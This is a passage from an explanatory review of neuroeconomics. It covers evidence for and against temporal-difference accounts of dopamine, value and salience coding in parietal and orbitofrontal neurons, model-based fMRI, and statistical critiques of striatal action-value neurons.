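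Jeong and colleagues also looked for a gradual shift of the error from juice to cue, and did not see it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with a 2022 study by Amo and colleagues, which reported one. Their conclusion applies to temporal-difference learning with the usual assumptions about how an animal divides time and events into states. The theory could probably fit the data if any set of states were allowed, but Jeong and colleagues argue that this freedom makes the general theory unfalsifiable at present.

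In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) taught rats that each of two cues predicted a different food, then also gave one of the foods when neither cue had appeared. The rats approached less in response to that food's cue, although the cue still predicted the food as well as before. The researchers included Janak, who had worked on the unblocking study, and Namboodiri, from the laboratory behind the retrospective theory.

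### One-tenth of the practice

In temporal-difference learning, the modeller chooses the learning rate $\alpha$. Once it is fixed, an animal that gets more pairings of cue and reward in an hour should learn more in that hour. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* and found it false over a wide range of intervals between rewards.

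Burke and colleagues played thirsty mice a quarter-second tone and then gave them a drop of sugar water. One group had 50 trials a day, about 60 seconds apart, and the other had 6, about 600 seconds apart. The mice with 60-second gaps took 94 trials on average to begin licking reliably at the tone, before the sugar water came. Those with 600-second gaps took only 8.8, so both groups learned in about the same total time. Dopamine responses to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials with the shorter gaps and 3.6 with the longer ones.

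Adding groups at 30 and 300 seconds gave a slope of −1.06 on a log-log plot of trials needed against the interval between rewards. A slope of −1 would mean that the number of trials was exactly inversely proportional to the interval. The rule failed at an interval of an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the 1.3 predicted by the line.

Several simpler explanations failed. Mice with six trials a day at 60-second intervals still learned slowly, so the advantage of longer intervals did not come from having fewer trials per day. Another 55 minutes in the apparatus after the last trial did not help them either. Playing extra tones without sugar during the long intervals did not slow learning. Burke and colleagues also separated the interval between rewards from the interval between cues by leaving out the sugar on half of the 60-second trials. These mice needed 45 rewards to learn, close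 to the roughly 44 expected if the interval between rewards mattered and far fewer than the roughly 91 expected if the interval between cues mattered.

The retrospective theory implies that an animal should learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart. If its memory is to cover roughly the last hour, it should give each reward a weight of about 1/60 if sixty came in that hour, and 1/6 if six did. Temporal-difference learning updates its estimates at every moment, whether or not a reward comes, so it gives no reason for the interval between rewards to set the learning rate.

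This finding concerns only $\alpha$, so dopamine neurons could still signal $\delta$ while something else adjusts the rate. A second result in the same study bears on $\delta$ itself. In the worked example, leaving out the juice on the second trial would produce an error of −0.5, while the error at the light is still zero. The dip should therefore appear no later than the burst at the cue. In the mice that got sugar on half of the trials, the cue response emerged after 25 trials without sugar, but the dip took 107. Dips are harder to detect than bursts, but that probably can't explain the whole delay, since the cue response reached 95 per cent of its maximum before the dip reached half of its maximum.

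### Repair or rescue

Supporters of the temporal-difference account have changed it many times, and some changes have strengthened it. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) borrowed one of these, distributional reinforcement learning, from artificial intelligence, where it had improved learning programs. Every unit in the standard algorithm learns the average reward, but in the distributional version some units adjust more to good surprises and others more to bad ones, so they settle on different predictions.

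Suppose a cue leads to 0 or 10 drops of juice with equal probability. A unit that weights positive and negative errors equally settles on a prediction of 5 drops. If a unit gives positive errors three times the weight, its prediction $V$ settles where $3(10-V)=V$, at 7.5. A unit that gives negative errors three times the weight settles at 2.5. If 5 drops then arrive, the unit predicting 7.5 signals a negative error and the unit predicting 2.5 signals a positive one. Together the units represent the spread of possible rewards as well as their average.

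Dabney and colleagues looked for this variety in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random. At 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired above their resting rate and 10 fired below it. Some unrelated difference between cells could have caused this, but the theory also predicted that neurons that respond more steeply to good surprises than to bad ones would need a larger reward before their response turned positive, and they did (p = 0.00008).

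In 2025, Masset et al. and Sousa et al. extended the idea from the size of rewards to their delay, with different discount factors in different dopamine neurons. Campbell et al. suggest that the balance of excitation and inhibition in each neuron's circuit sets its discount factor. They have yet to test whether the circuit predicts how patient an animal is.

A repair to the theory counts as confirmation when it correctly predicts something it wasn't designed to produce. The link between steepness and turning point was such a prediction. Gershman's account of ramps was weaker at first, because he chose the curve to produce the ramp. It gained support when later experiments found that ramps behave like the rate of change of an underlying quantity. But Jeong and colleagues can also reproduce ramps, so ramps no longer favour either theory.

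Burke and colleagues tried to fix the temporal-difference model themselves by making its learning rate proportional to the interval between rewards. This greatly improved the fit, but the model still took longer to learn at longer intervals. The rule also came from the rival retrospective theory, so the fix is ad hoc until someone derives the rule from temporal-difference theory itself. The retrospective theory has weaknesses too. Jeong and colleagues assume that animals know the right timescale for their environment, and both the 2022 tests and the 2026 study come largely from one laboratory.

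Another revision of the theory drops the idea that the error is about value. Dudhabhate and Costa describe proposals in which dopamine neurons signal errors about many features of the world, such as which food arrived. These proposals accommodate the sensory responses, but they abandon the claim that made dopamine so interesting to neuroeconomists, that it signals how much better or worse an outcome is than expected as a single quantity.

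None of this has overturned the response pattern reported in 1997. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* attributes it to most midbrain dopamine neurons, and Dudhabhate and Costa call it probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. Jeong and colleagues require their own algorithm to reproduce it. They do not reject prediction errors in general, since their algorithm includes errors about how often events occur. The dispute is over what the brain predicts and how it learns to predict it, and the burst, the silence and the dip fit more than one answer.

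## How were value-coding neurons found in the orbitofrontal cortex?

Reward prediction errors help an animal learn what its options are worth, but they do not explain how it chooses between options it already knows. Economic theory is about that choice, and in the late 1990s some neuroscientists began using it to look for neurons whose firing varies with an option's value. One of the first searches took place in an area that helps control eye movements, not in the orbitofrontal cortex.

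### Gains and probabilities in the parietal cortex

Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, recorded from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a patch of cortex towards the back of the head. Physiologists usually described neurons there as sensory or motor. Platt and Glimcher pointed out that nearly every theory of choice also needs to include how much an action could gain and how probable that gain is. The oldest such theory, from the seventeenth-century *Port-Royal Logic*, multiplies the two. If monkeys choose in a similar way, the activity of some neurons should vary with gain and probability even when everything the monkey sees and does stays the same.

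In Platt and Glimcher's experiment, a monkey looked at a central light while two others came on, one of them in the recorded neuron's response field, the region of space to which it responds. The central light then turned red or green to show which of the two the monkey had to look at for juice. Every hundred trials or so, the experimenters changed how much juice each eye movement earned. One neuron fired more before a movement that earned 0.26 millilitres than before the same movement when it earned 0.09. Of 40 neurons, 62.5 per cent showed an effect of the amount in at least one of six time windows. For a further 20 neurons, the amounts stayed fixed and the probability of each instruction changed, and 75 per cent showed an effect. With six windows and a 5 per cent threshold, about a quarter of neurons would show an effect by chance, so these percentages are somewhat inflated, but both are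 still far above that level.

In a second experiment, the monkeys were free to look at either light. Platt and Glimcher estimated the value of a movement from how much more juice it had earned than the alternative over the previous ten trials. Firing followed this estimate in 56 per cent of 36 neurons, mostly early in the trial. By the time the eyes moved, firing depended mainly on where the eyes were going.

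Following decision theory, the experimenters varied reward amount and probability. But they varied them one at a time, so they could not tell whether any neuron multiplied the two, as the theory requires.

### The snake and the 20-dollar bill

Larger rewards also attract more attention, and many physiologists already thought that LIP neurons signalled where an animal was attending, so the firing could have reflected attention instead of value. Platt and Glimcher had two arguments against this. In an earlier experiment, LIP neurons had responded no more to a distracting light that the monkey needed to watch than to one it could ignore. And in the free-choice task, firing followed value even before the two lights came on. The second result does not rule out attention, because the lights always appeared in the same two places and a monkey could attend in advance to the place where the better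 one was due.

Experiments that use only rewards cannot show whether a neuron encodes value or salience, the power of a stimulus to capture attention, because both increase with the size of the reward. Penalties separate the two, since a larger penalty is more salient but has lower value. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look Here!* (2012) gives the example of a 20-dollar bill and a snake on a busy street. Both catch the eye, but you would pick up only the bill.

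Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson published the experiment in 2012, and Leathers (2015) describes it at length in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain*. Monkeys chose between pictures that stood for a large or small amount of water, or for a long or short penalty. During a penalty, they had to hold their gaze away from the centre of the screen. For one monkey the penalties lasted 1 and 8 seconds. The monkeys chose by value, taking the larger reward and the shorter penalty. As a group, the 67 LIP neurons fired more for the larger reward but also more for the longer penalty, whereas neurons that coded value would have fired less for the longer penalty.

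Supporters of the value account, including William Newsome, replied in 2013 that Leathers and Olson had studied unsuitable neurons, whose activity while the monkey waited to move its eyes was unusual for LIP. Leathers answers that the neurons had the property on which the value account rested, because early in the trial they fired more when a movement would earn more. Three of them, admittedly a small number, also showed all the usual features of waiting activity, and they too fired more for the longer penalty. The critics had not disputed that the neurons Leathers and Olson studied fired more for a longer penalty, and this result undermines the inference that an LIP neuron codes value because it fires more for more juice, whichever LIP neurons are studied. In a further experiment, Leathers used pictures so alike that the better one could not attract attention by its appearance. The monkeys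 could still tell them apart well enough to choose, but early in the trial LIP firing no longer depended on the reward.

The theories of choice that Platt and Glimcher started from do not include salience, so their experiment had no condition in which the more salient option was the worse one. Leathers recounts that Matthew Roesch and Olson used both rewards and penalties in a 2004 study. They found that orbitofrontal neurons fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as neurons that code value should, while neurons in the premotor cortex, which prepares movements, fired more for both.

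### Raisins, apple and cereal

Physiologists already knew that orbitofrontal neurons respond to food. *Hippocampal Discoveries* describes how an earlier group studied the orbitofrontal cortex because anatomy and brain lesions suggested it was a source of reward signals in the hypothalamus. The group found neurons whose activity reflected which foods a monkey preferred.

In 1999 Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz examined how such a neuron responds when the monkey's preferences stay the same but the alternative food changes. A picture showed the monkey which of two levers to touch and which food it would get. In separate choice trials, the monkeys chose raisins over apple, apple over cereal, and raisins over cereal at least 90 per cent of the time. During recording, each block of trials used only two of the three foods.

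In a block of trials with raisins and apple, one neuron fired while the monkey waited for a raisin but not while it waited for apple. In a block with apple and cereal, the same neuron fired for apple. The apple was physically the same in both blocks and differed only in rank, since the monkey preferred raisins to apple and apple to cereal. Of 65 neurons that distinguished between foods, 40 had responses that depended on the pairing. Of these, 27 fired more for whichever food the monkey preferred, and 13 for whichever it liked less. Nearly all the responses of the other 25 were to raisins or to cereal, regardless of the pairing.

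Tremblay and Schultz concluded that the 40 neurons coded relative preference. If so, this is a problem for the idea of a common currency, since apple would have no value of its own for the brain to compare with anything outside the block. But the experiment used very little theory, since it needed only an order of preference. Nobody had measured how much better a raisin was than a piece of apple, so nobody could check whether the firing was proportional to value.

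### An exchange rate between juices

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad of Harvard Medical School measured the subjective value of juices in an experiment published in 2006. They used a task from economics in which the chooser picks between two goods offered in varying amounts, and so has to trade quality against quantity. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, explain the principle with ice cream. Someone who is indifferent between one scoop of chocolate and two of vanilla values the one scoop of chocolate as much as the two of vanilla.

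A monkey cannot report that it is indifferent between two juices, so the experimenter looks for the amounts at which it chooses each one half the time. If the monkey prefers juice A to juice B, it will choose one drop of A over one drop of B, but it will switch to B when offered enough of it. In between, it sometimes chooses A and sometimes B. The experimenter plots the percentage of B choices against the ratio of the amounts, fits an S-shaped curve, and takes its midpoint as the exchange rate between the juices. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (Rustichini, Conen and colleagues, 2017) describes a session in which this rate was 4.1 drops of B to one of A. The monkey sometimes took three drops of B over one of A and sometimes turned down six, so the exchange rate summarises choices that were not perfectly consistent.

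With an exchange rate, the experimenter can calculate how a neuron should respond on each trial if it codes a given variable. For example, if one drop of A is worth three drops of B, the experimenter can express all values in drops of B.

| Offer | Choice | Value of A offered | Value of B offered | Chosen value | Total value | Value difference | Drops drunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 1 B | A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
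| 1 A or 2 B | A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 A or 6 B | B | 3 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 A or 4 B | A | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 2 |

A neuron that fires at 5 spikes per second plus 2 for every unit of chosen value should fire at 11, 11, 17 and 17 in the four rows. If it started from the same baseline but added 2 for every drop of juice instead, it should fire at 7, 7, 17 and 9. The last two rows help distinguish these possibilities because the monkey drinks six drops of one juice or two of the other, and we know only from the monkey's choices that these are worth the same.

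Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex and treated the firing of one neuron in one time window as a "response". They fitted the responses with a straight line against each candidate variable, and asked which few variables accounted best for the whole population. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that three did significantly better than the many others, which included total value, value difference and the value of the rejected juice:

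- Offer value: the firing follows the value of one of the two juices on offer, whichever the monkey goes on to choose.
- Chosen value: the firing follows the value of the juice the monkey chooses, whichever juice that is.
- Chosen juice: the firing takes one level if the monkey chooses A and another if it chooses B, regardless of amount. The early papers called these "taste" cells.

Slides by Padoa-Schioppa (2010) list 937 offer value responses and 817 chosen value responses. A neuron can contribute a response in several time windows, so there were fewer neurons than responses. Some neurons fired less as value rose.

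The firing also did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey moved its eyes to get it. This independence is the main contrast with LIP, where neurons are sensitive to the value of a location or an action, according to *Neuronal representations of value*. It suggested that monkeys choose between goods before working out the movement.

Economic theory had supplied the trade-off task and the exchange rate, and most of the competing variables came from arithmetic on values. But the method can only find the best variable on the list, and the list depends on the task and on what the experimenter thought of. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two options one after the other. When the second appeared, many orbitofrontal neurons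 coded the difference in value, one of the variables not selected in 2006. *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs* reports recordings from 786 neurons in a task where each option also carried a high or low cost of action. Some neurons coded the value of a particular juice, as before. Others, to the researchers' surprise, coded the value of the high-cost option or of the low-cost option, which were not variables in the original task.

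The values in the table also rest on the assumption that two drops are worth twice as much as one. The monkeys' choices cannot establish this. If every value were replaced by its square root, the monkey would still choose A in the first, second and fourth rows and B in the third. Choices between guaranteed amounts fix the exchange rate but not how value grows with amount, which is why von Neumann and Morgenstern needed gambles. In the neural recordings, Rustichini and colleagues found that firing rose almost linearly with the amount of juice on average across 447 offer value responses, though individual responses curved one way or the other.

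If the neurons code value rather than something specific to juice, their firing should also track other kinds of trade-offs. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite recordings in which orbitofrontal firing tracked trade-offs between juice and delay, and between juice and effort. In another experiment, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and orbitofrontal firing tracked the value implied by that trade. In rats and mice, by contrast, separate groups of orbitofrontal neurons code the amount of food and the delay, and firing depends on location. These differences from monkeys could reflect either a different brain or different tasks.

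These findings are all correlational. Electrical stimulation and lesions have since given some evidence that choices depend on the orbitofrontal cortex, and researchers seriously dispute whether the signal should be called value.

### The same juice on a different menu

The Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) introduces the next experiment with a diner who prefers lobster to steak and steak to salmon, and so can order the lobster without reconsidering the salmon. In that experiment, published in print in 2008, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad turned the transitivity axiom into a prediction about single neurons.

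A chooser can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if its values shift with the alternative, for example if A is worth a lot when offered with B and little when offered with C. A chooser whose values don't shift in this way must have transitive preferences. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad called this stability of values menu invariance. It also constrains the exchange rates between goods. If one drop of A is worth three of B, and one drop of B is worth two of C, then one drop of A must be worth six of C.

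The experiment offered monkeys three juices, two at a time. A neuron that coded the value of apple juice fired in the same way for a given amount of it whether the other offer was grape juice or water. This menu invariance could explain why the choices of monkeys and people are mostly transitive, provided that those choices depend on these neurons. Researchers could not have inferred menu invariance from the monkeys' behaviour alone, because values that shifted a little with the menu, but never enough to reverse a preference, would also produce transitive choices. Behavioural economists can also design choices in which people reliably violate transitivity. As of 2011, Padoa-Schioppa and Cai still considered it an open question when menu invariance fails.

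### Stretching the scale

The 2008 result seems to contradict Tremblay and Schultz, whose neurons responded to apple or not depending on the other food. The proposed resolution is range adaptation. An offer value neuron adjusts its sensitivity so that its firing covers whatever range of values is currently on offer. Padoa-Schioppa's slides give the rule as

$$r=c_0+\Delta\,\frac{V}{\Delta V},$$

where $r$ is the firing rate, $c_0$ the rate for an offer of nothing, $\Delta$ the amount by which the neuron's firing can change, $V$ the value on offer, and $\Delta V$ the range of values in the session. With $c_0=5$ and $\Delta=20$, an offer worth 2 produces 25 spikes per second in a session where values run from 0 to 2, but only 9 where they run from 0 to 10.

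Padoa-Schioppa and Cai estimate that neurons need 10 to 20 trials or more to adapt fully to a new range of values. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad mixed the three pairings of juices within a session, so the range stayed the same from one pairing to the next. Tremblay and Schultz kept each pairing of foods in its own block, which gave the neurons time to adapt. If a raisin is worth 4, apple 2 and cereal 1, a neuron that scales its firing to the range of values in the block will respond least to apple in the raisin block and most to apple in the cereal block, as the neurons Tremblay and Schultz recorded did.

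A neuron that only ranked the two foods would respond the same way, so the 1999 data fit both ranking and range adaptation. Distinguishing them requires blocks with three or more values. If offers are worth 1, 2 and 10, a neuron that ranks them would respond to the 2 at the midpoint of its range, while one that adapts to the range would respond only a ninth of the way up. The juice experiments used many different amounts, and the neurons' responses were nearly linear in value, which favours range adaptation. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai therefore reinterpret the 1999 neurons as coding values, including how far apart they are, rather than just their order.

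The economists' axioms allow this, since the zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, but they do not predict it. The idea came from research on the senses. Sensory physiologists also had a theory that a neuron should devote most of its firing range to the stimuli it receives most often, and Rustichini and colleagues tested it on offer value cells. In one session, 169 of 247 trials offered one drop of juice A and only 39 offered two or three. A neuron that transmitted as much information as possible would have used about four-fifths of its range for the step from no juice to one drop, while a neuron whose firing rate rose in a straight line would have used a third. On average across the population, the responses were close to straight lines, and their slight curvature was in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. Rustichini and colleagues then proposed judging the responses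 by the value of what the animal ends up choosing, and proved that range adaptation is the best policy by that standard if the lines have to be straight.

Adaptation ought to distort the monkey's choices. Suppose offers of juice A range from 0 to 2 drops and offers of juice B from 0 to 5. One drop of A then drives the A neurons to half their firing range, and 2.5 drops of B do the same to the B neurons. If the brain simply compared the two firing rates, the monkey would treat these offers as equal. If the experimenter then raised the maximum offer of B to 10 drops and the neurons adapted, one drop of A would match five of B. The exchange rate would have doubled without any change in either juice.

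Rustichini and colleagues tested this in 220 sessions by halving or doubling the range of one juice partway through. If the brain compared firing rates without correcting for the range, the exchange rate between the juices should have changed by a factor of two. The monkeys' preferences barely changed, with an average ratio of 1.006 between the two exchange rates, so some later stage must correct for the range, perhaps by rescaling the connections from these neurons. The same firing rate can therefore stand for two drops in one session and ten in another, and an experimenter needs to know the range of offers in a session to read a juice's value from an offer value neuron.

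## What did model-based searches find in the striatum and the human brain?

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad could calculate the value of every offer from one exchange rate per session. In a learning task, value changes with each reward, which the experimenter cannot see. From about 2003, researchers used model-based analysis to estimate these changes. They fitted a learning model to the choices of a person or animal, used the model to estimate the hidden value or prediction error on every trial, and then looked for brain activity that rose and fell with the estimates.

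### From choices to a hidden variable

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between a left and a right button, each of which sometimes pays a coin. The researcher first chooses a model of how the person learns. In the most common one, the person keeps an action value $Q$ for each button, the reward she expects from pressing it. After each press, the value of that button changes by a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction error $r-Q$, where $r$ is the reward she received, and the other value stays the same. This is much like Rescorla and Wagner's rule.

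Her chance of pressing the left button depends on the difference between the two values:

$$P(\text{left})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(Q_L-Q_R)}}.$$

If $\beta$ is 0 she presses at random, and if it is large she almost always presses the button with the higher value.

The researcher then looks for the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the person's actual choices most probable, and runs her choices and rewards through the model again with those numbers. With $\alpha=0.5$ and both values starting at 0, five trials might look like this:

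| Trial | Choice | Reward | $Q_L$ before | $Q_R$ before | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Left | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 4 | Right | 1 | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Right | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Finally, the researcher uses regression to test whether brain activity follows one of the columns. For a single neuron, the activity is the number of spikes on each trial. For fMRI, the researcher first spreads each column out in time to match the slow blood response, then runs the test on every voxel, a small cube of tissue in the scan.

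### Prediction errors in the human striatum

*Temporal Prediction Errors in a Passive Learning Task Activate Human Striatum* (McClure, Berns and Montague, 2003) was one of the first human studies of prediction errors, and it used no fitted model. Eighteen people got a squirt of juice six seconds after a flash of light, about 50 times, until they expected it. On six later trials the juice came four seconds late. The late juice produced a larger signal in the left putamen, part of the striatum, than juice that came on time (peak t = 4.68). When the juice failed to come at the usual moment, the signal there was lower than at a moment when no juice was due (t = 4.18). Ten other people saw a red light instead of getting juice, and no region showed either effect.

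A t-value measures how clearly an effect stands out from the noise, not how big it is. A peak t-value overstates that clarity because it comes from the voxel with the strongest result. McClure and colleagues had also expected an effect in the nucleus accumbens, but their whole-brain analysis showed none there. When they examined that region separately, they found a larger response to late juice but no dip for missing juice.

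*Temporal Difference Models and Reward-Related Learning in the Human Brain* (O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues, 2003) used the full model-based method. It calculated a temporal-difference error for people who were learning that a cue predicted a pleasant taste, and found that this error correlated with activity in the ventral (lower) striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex. The two papers appeared in the same issue of *Neuron*, where a commentary, *Principles of pleasure prediction* (2003), described them as some of the strongest evidence so far that the dopamine theory applied to people.

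A year later, O'Doherty, Dayan and colleagues (2004) used a more specific theory, the actor-critic model, in *Dissociable Roles of Ventral and Dorsal Striatum in Instrumental Conditioning*. In this model, a critic learns to predict reward and an actor learns the policy, both from prediction errors. If different parts of the striatum do these two jobs, the actor's part should respond to prediction errors mainly when the person has a choice to make.

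The participants chose between two pictures, one of which brought juice 60 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In a second task, the computer chose and they only reported which picture it had picked. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the prediction error in both tasks, with peak z-values between 3.4 and 4.2. Activity in the caudate nucleus, in the dorsal (upper) striatum, followed it only when people chose for themselves (z = 3.84). An effect can be significant in one task and not in another even if its size barely differs between them, so the two tasks also had to be compared directly. That comparison confirmed the difference in the caudate (z = 3.78). The result fits the actor-critic model, although people may also have paid more attention to the outcomes of their own choices.

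### A map of subjective value

Researchers used the same method to look for subjective value in choices that involve no learning. People usually value money less the longer they have to wait for it, and a common formula for this is

$$SV=\frac{A}{1+kD},$$

where $A$ is the amount, $D$ the delay and $k$ the person's impatience. An offer of 40 dollars in 30 days is worth 20 dollars to someone with a $k$ of 1/30 per day, but 32 dollars to someone with a $k$ of 1/120. A region that signals subjective value should therefore respond differently to the same offer in these two people. In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher reported that activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back on the inner surface of the brain, tracked the value of delayed money that people's own choices revealed.

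By 2011 there were enough imaging studies of value to combine. In *The valuation system*, Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) collected 206 of them, with 3,857 participants in total but a median of 17 per study. For each voxel, they counted the studies that had reported an effect within 10 millimetres, and compared that count with the number expected if the effects were placed at random in grey matter. They left out studies that had searched only regions chosen beforehand, because including them would have overstated the evidence for the regions researchers already expected to find.

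In 200 of the studies, activity somewhere in the brain rose with subjective value, including 145 studies where it rose in the striatum and 112 where it rose in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Only 77 studies reported activity that fell as value rose, 22 of them in the striatum and 12 in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The positive effects in both regions appeared for money and for rewards such as food, both when people made a decision and when they received the outcome. A common currency would produce this overlap, but so would separate groups of neurons for money and food that lie close together, because a voxel contains many neurons.

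The meta-analysis shows where effects occur, not how large they are. Bartra and colleagues chose to analyze locations partly because researchers often leave null results unpublished, which inflates average effect sizes but is less likely to distort locations.

They also found a likely confusion between value and salience. In the anterior insula and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, activity rose with value in some studies and fell in others. This would happen if these regions respond strongly to both large rewards and large penalties, as the LIP neurons in Leathers and Olson's study did. Distinguishing value from salience requires testing penalties, as it did for those neurons, but only 37 studies supplied results on penalties, compared with 127 on rewards.

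Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is also hard to interpret as a value signal. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, combined 466 experiments and found that part of the value map overlaps considerably with the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people are not busy with a task. If good offers are easy to accept, activity in the overlapping part could rise with value because the person has less to think about.

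### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues showed in 2020 how much an imaging result can depend on who analyses the data. They gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people who had made decisions about gambles. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reports that the teams received the raw data and an optional preprocessed version, and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether activity in a given brain region was significantly related to a given feature of the task.

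*The Failure of Blobology* reports that the proportion of teams answering yes ranged from about 6 per cent for some hypotheses to 84 per cent for another. For five of the nine hypotheses, it was between 22 and 37 per cent, so two teams picked at random would have disagreed between 35 and 47 per cent of the time. Because the teams had the same data and tested the same hypotheses, the disagreement must come from their choices during the analysis.

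This makes any one of the 206 studies in the meta-analysis weak evidence. Analysts' choices are less likely to explain why 145 of the studies agree about the striatum, unless most analysts make choices that favour it.

### Action values and slow drift

Single-neuron recordings are less coarse than fMRI, and the learning model predicts that an action-value neuron for "left" should follow $Q_L$ whether or not the animal goes left. In 2005 Samejima and colleagues reported such neurons in the monkey striatum. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) says that prominent studies using similar methods classified 10 to 40 per cent of striatal neurons as action-value neurons, depending on the statistical threshold. By then most researchers considered the existence of these neurons settled.

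The standard test regresses a neuron's spike counts on both action values. Researchers classify the neuron as an action-value neuron if the t-value is above 2 or below −2 for exactly one of them. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded an action value, the test identified 42 per cent of them. It also classified 42 per cent of simulated neurons whose firing rates drifted randomly, unrelated to the task, as action-value neurons, although fewer than 10 per cent should have passed by chance.

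The error arises because action values and firing rates both change slowly. The reward probabilities stay the same for a block of perhaps 40 trials and then switch, so $Q_L$ rises during one block and falls during another. A neuron's firing may also drift over the session, for example because the animal gets tired or less thirsty. Suppose that firing and $Q_L$ both happen to be low in the first block and high in the second. The regression counts this as about 80 independent observations, but the real number is closer to two, since neighbouring trials mostly repeat each other. Two slowly changing series therefore correlate by chance much more often than the test assumes.

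Lengthening the simulated sessions to twice as many blocks did not make false positives less frequent, because with more trials, a smaller effect is enough to pass the test.

The activity of real neurons drifts enough to distort tests for value signals. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested recordings from other experiments against action values from their own simulations, which could not have influenced the neurons.

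| Neurons | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated, encoding an action value | 42% |
| Simulated, drifting at random | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats, tested against unrelated values | 43% |

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed a stricter test, in which a neuron's activity has to correlate better with the action values from its own session than with those from sessions on other days. They applied it to the rat basal ganglia recordings, using the values the rats had learned. The standard test classified 32 per cent of the neurons as action-value neurons, and the stricter test classified 3.6 per cent. The stricter test misses more real cases, but probably not enough to explain this drop, since it identified 29 per cent of the true action-value neurons in the simulations.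 The recordings came from the ventral striatum and a neighbouring structure. The best-known results came from the dorsal striatum, and they could not check those because the raw data were not public.

### A policy that looks like a value

A second problem is that, even if no neuron drifts, the standard test can mistake neurons that represent a policy for neurons that represent action values. Hayden and Niv's example of the four actions showed that an agent can learn a policy without storing values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated such an agent, which stored only a number that set its probability of choosing left. They gave it neurons that fired in proportion to that probability, and analysed the results as if the agent had learned action values. The standard test classified 38 per cent of these policy neurons as action-value neurons.

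The probability of choosing left goes up with $Q_L$ and down with $Q_R$, so a policy neuron should correlate with both. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one of the two correlations passes the threshold. The researcher then concludes that the neuron is unrelated to the other value, when the data were too noisy to show the correlation.

One remedy is to test whether a neuron follows both the sum and the difference of the two values. An action-value neuron should follow both. A policy neuron follows the difference $Q_L-Q_R$ but should be unrelated to the sum $Q_L+Q_R$ if both values vary equally. If the experimenter also varies the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial and marks each combination with a colour, slow drift can no longer be mistaken for learning. In simulations of this design, 32 per cent of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5 per cent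 of policy neurons and 0.2 per cent of drifting neurons.

### What survived correction

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalysing their own earlier recordings, mainly from 27 rats that chose between the two arms of a maze for water. They first simulated neurons with drift matched to those recordings. The standard test falsely identified a little over 10 per cent of the simulated neurons as action-value neurons, where 5 per cent would be expected. This excess was far smaller than in the 2018 simulations. However, they matched the drift from one trial to the next, whereas Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had argued that the harmful drift lasts for tens of trials and is very hard to measure in a session of a few hundred.

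They then applied four corrections. Action-value signals remained significant under three of them in every area except the dorsolateral striatum. Fewer neurons passed the fourth, the comparison with other sessions, but the signals were still significant in several areas, including parts of the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Shin and colleagues consider this comparison too strict for their experiment. The better arm always switched at the end of a block, and blocks had similar lengths every day, so the action values on one day resembled those on another, or their mirror image. A real action-value neuron would therefore also correlate with values from other days.

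The corrected results support a weaker claim than the original one. Information about action values seems to be present in much of the brain, but there is little sign that the striatum contains a separate set of neurons for it. Depending on the area, 26 to 63 per cent of the neurons that responded to an action value also followed the sum of the two values, and 13 to 43 per cent followed the difference. Few responded to an action value alone. Recordings from three monkeys, in a task where the values varied randomly between trials, showed a similar mixture.

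### When the wrong parameter works

Wilson and Niv (2015) showed in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* that the search often succeeds even when a researcher fits the model badly. They examined how closely prediction errors from different learning rates match in experiments where the chances of reward stay fixed.

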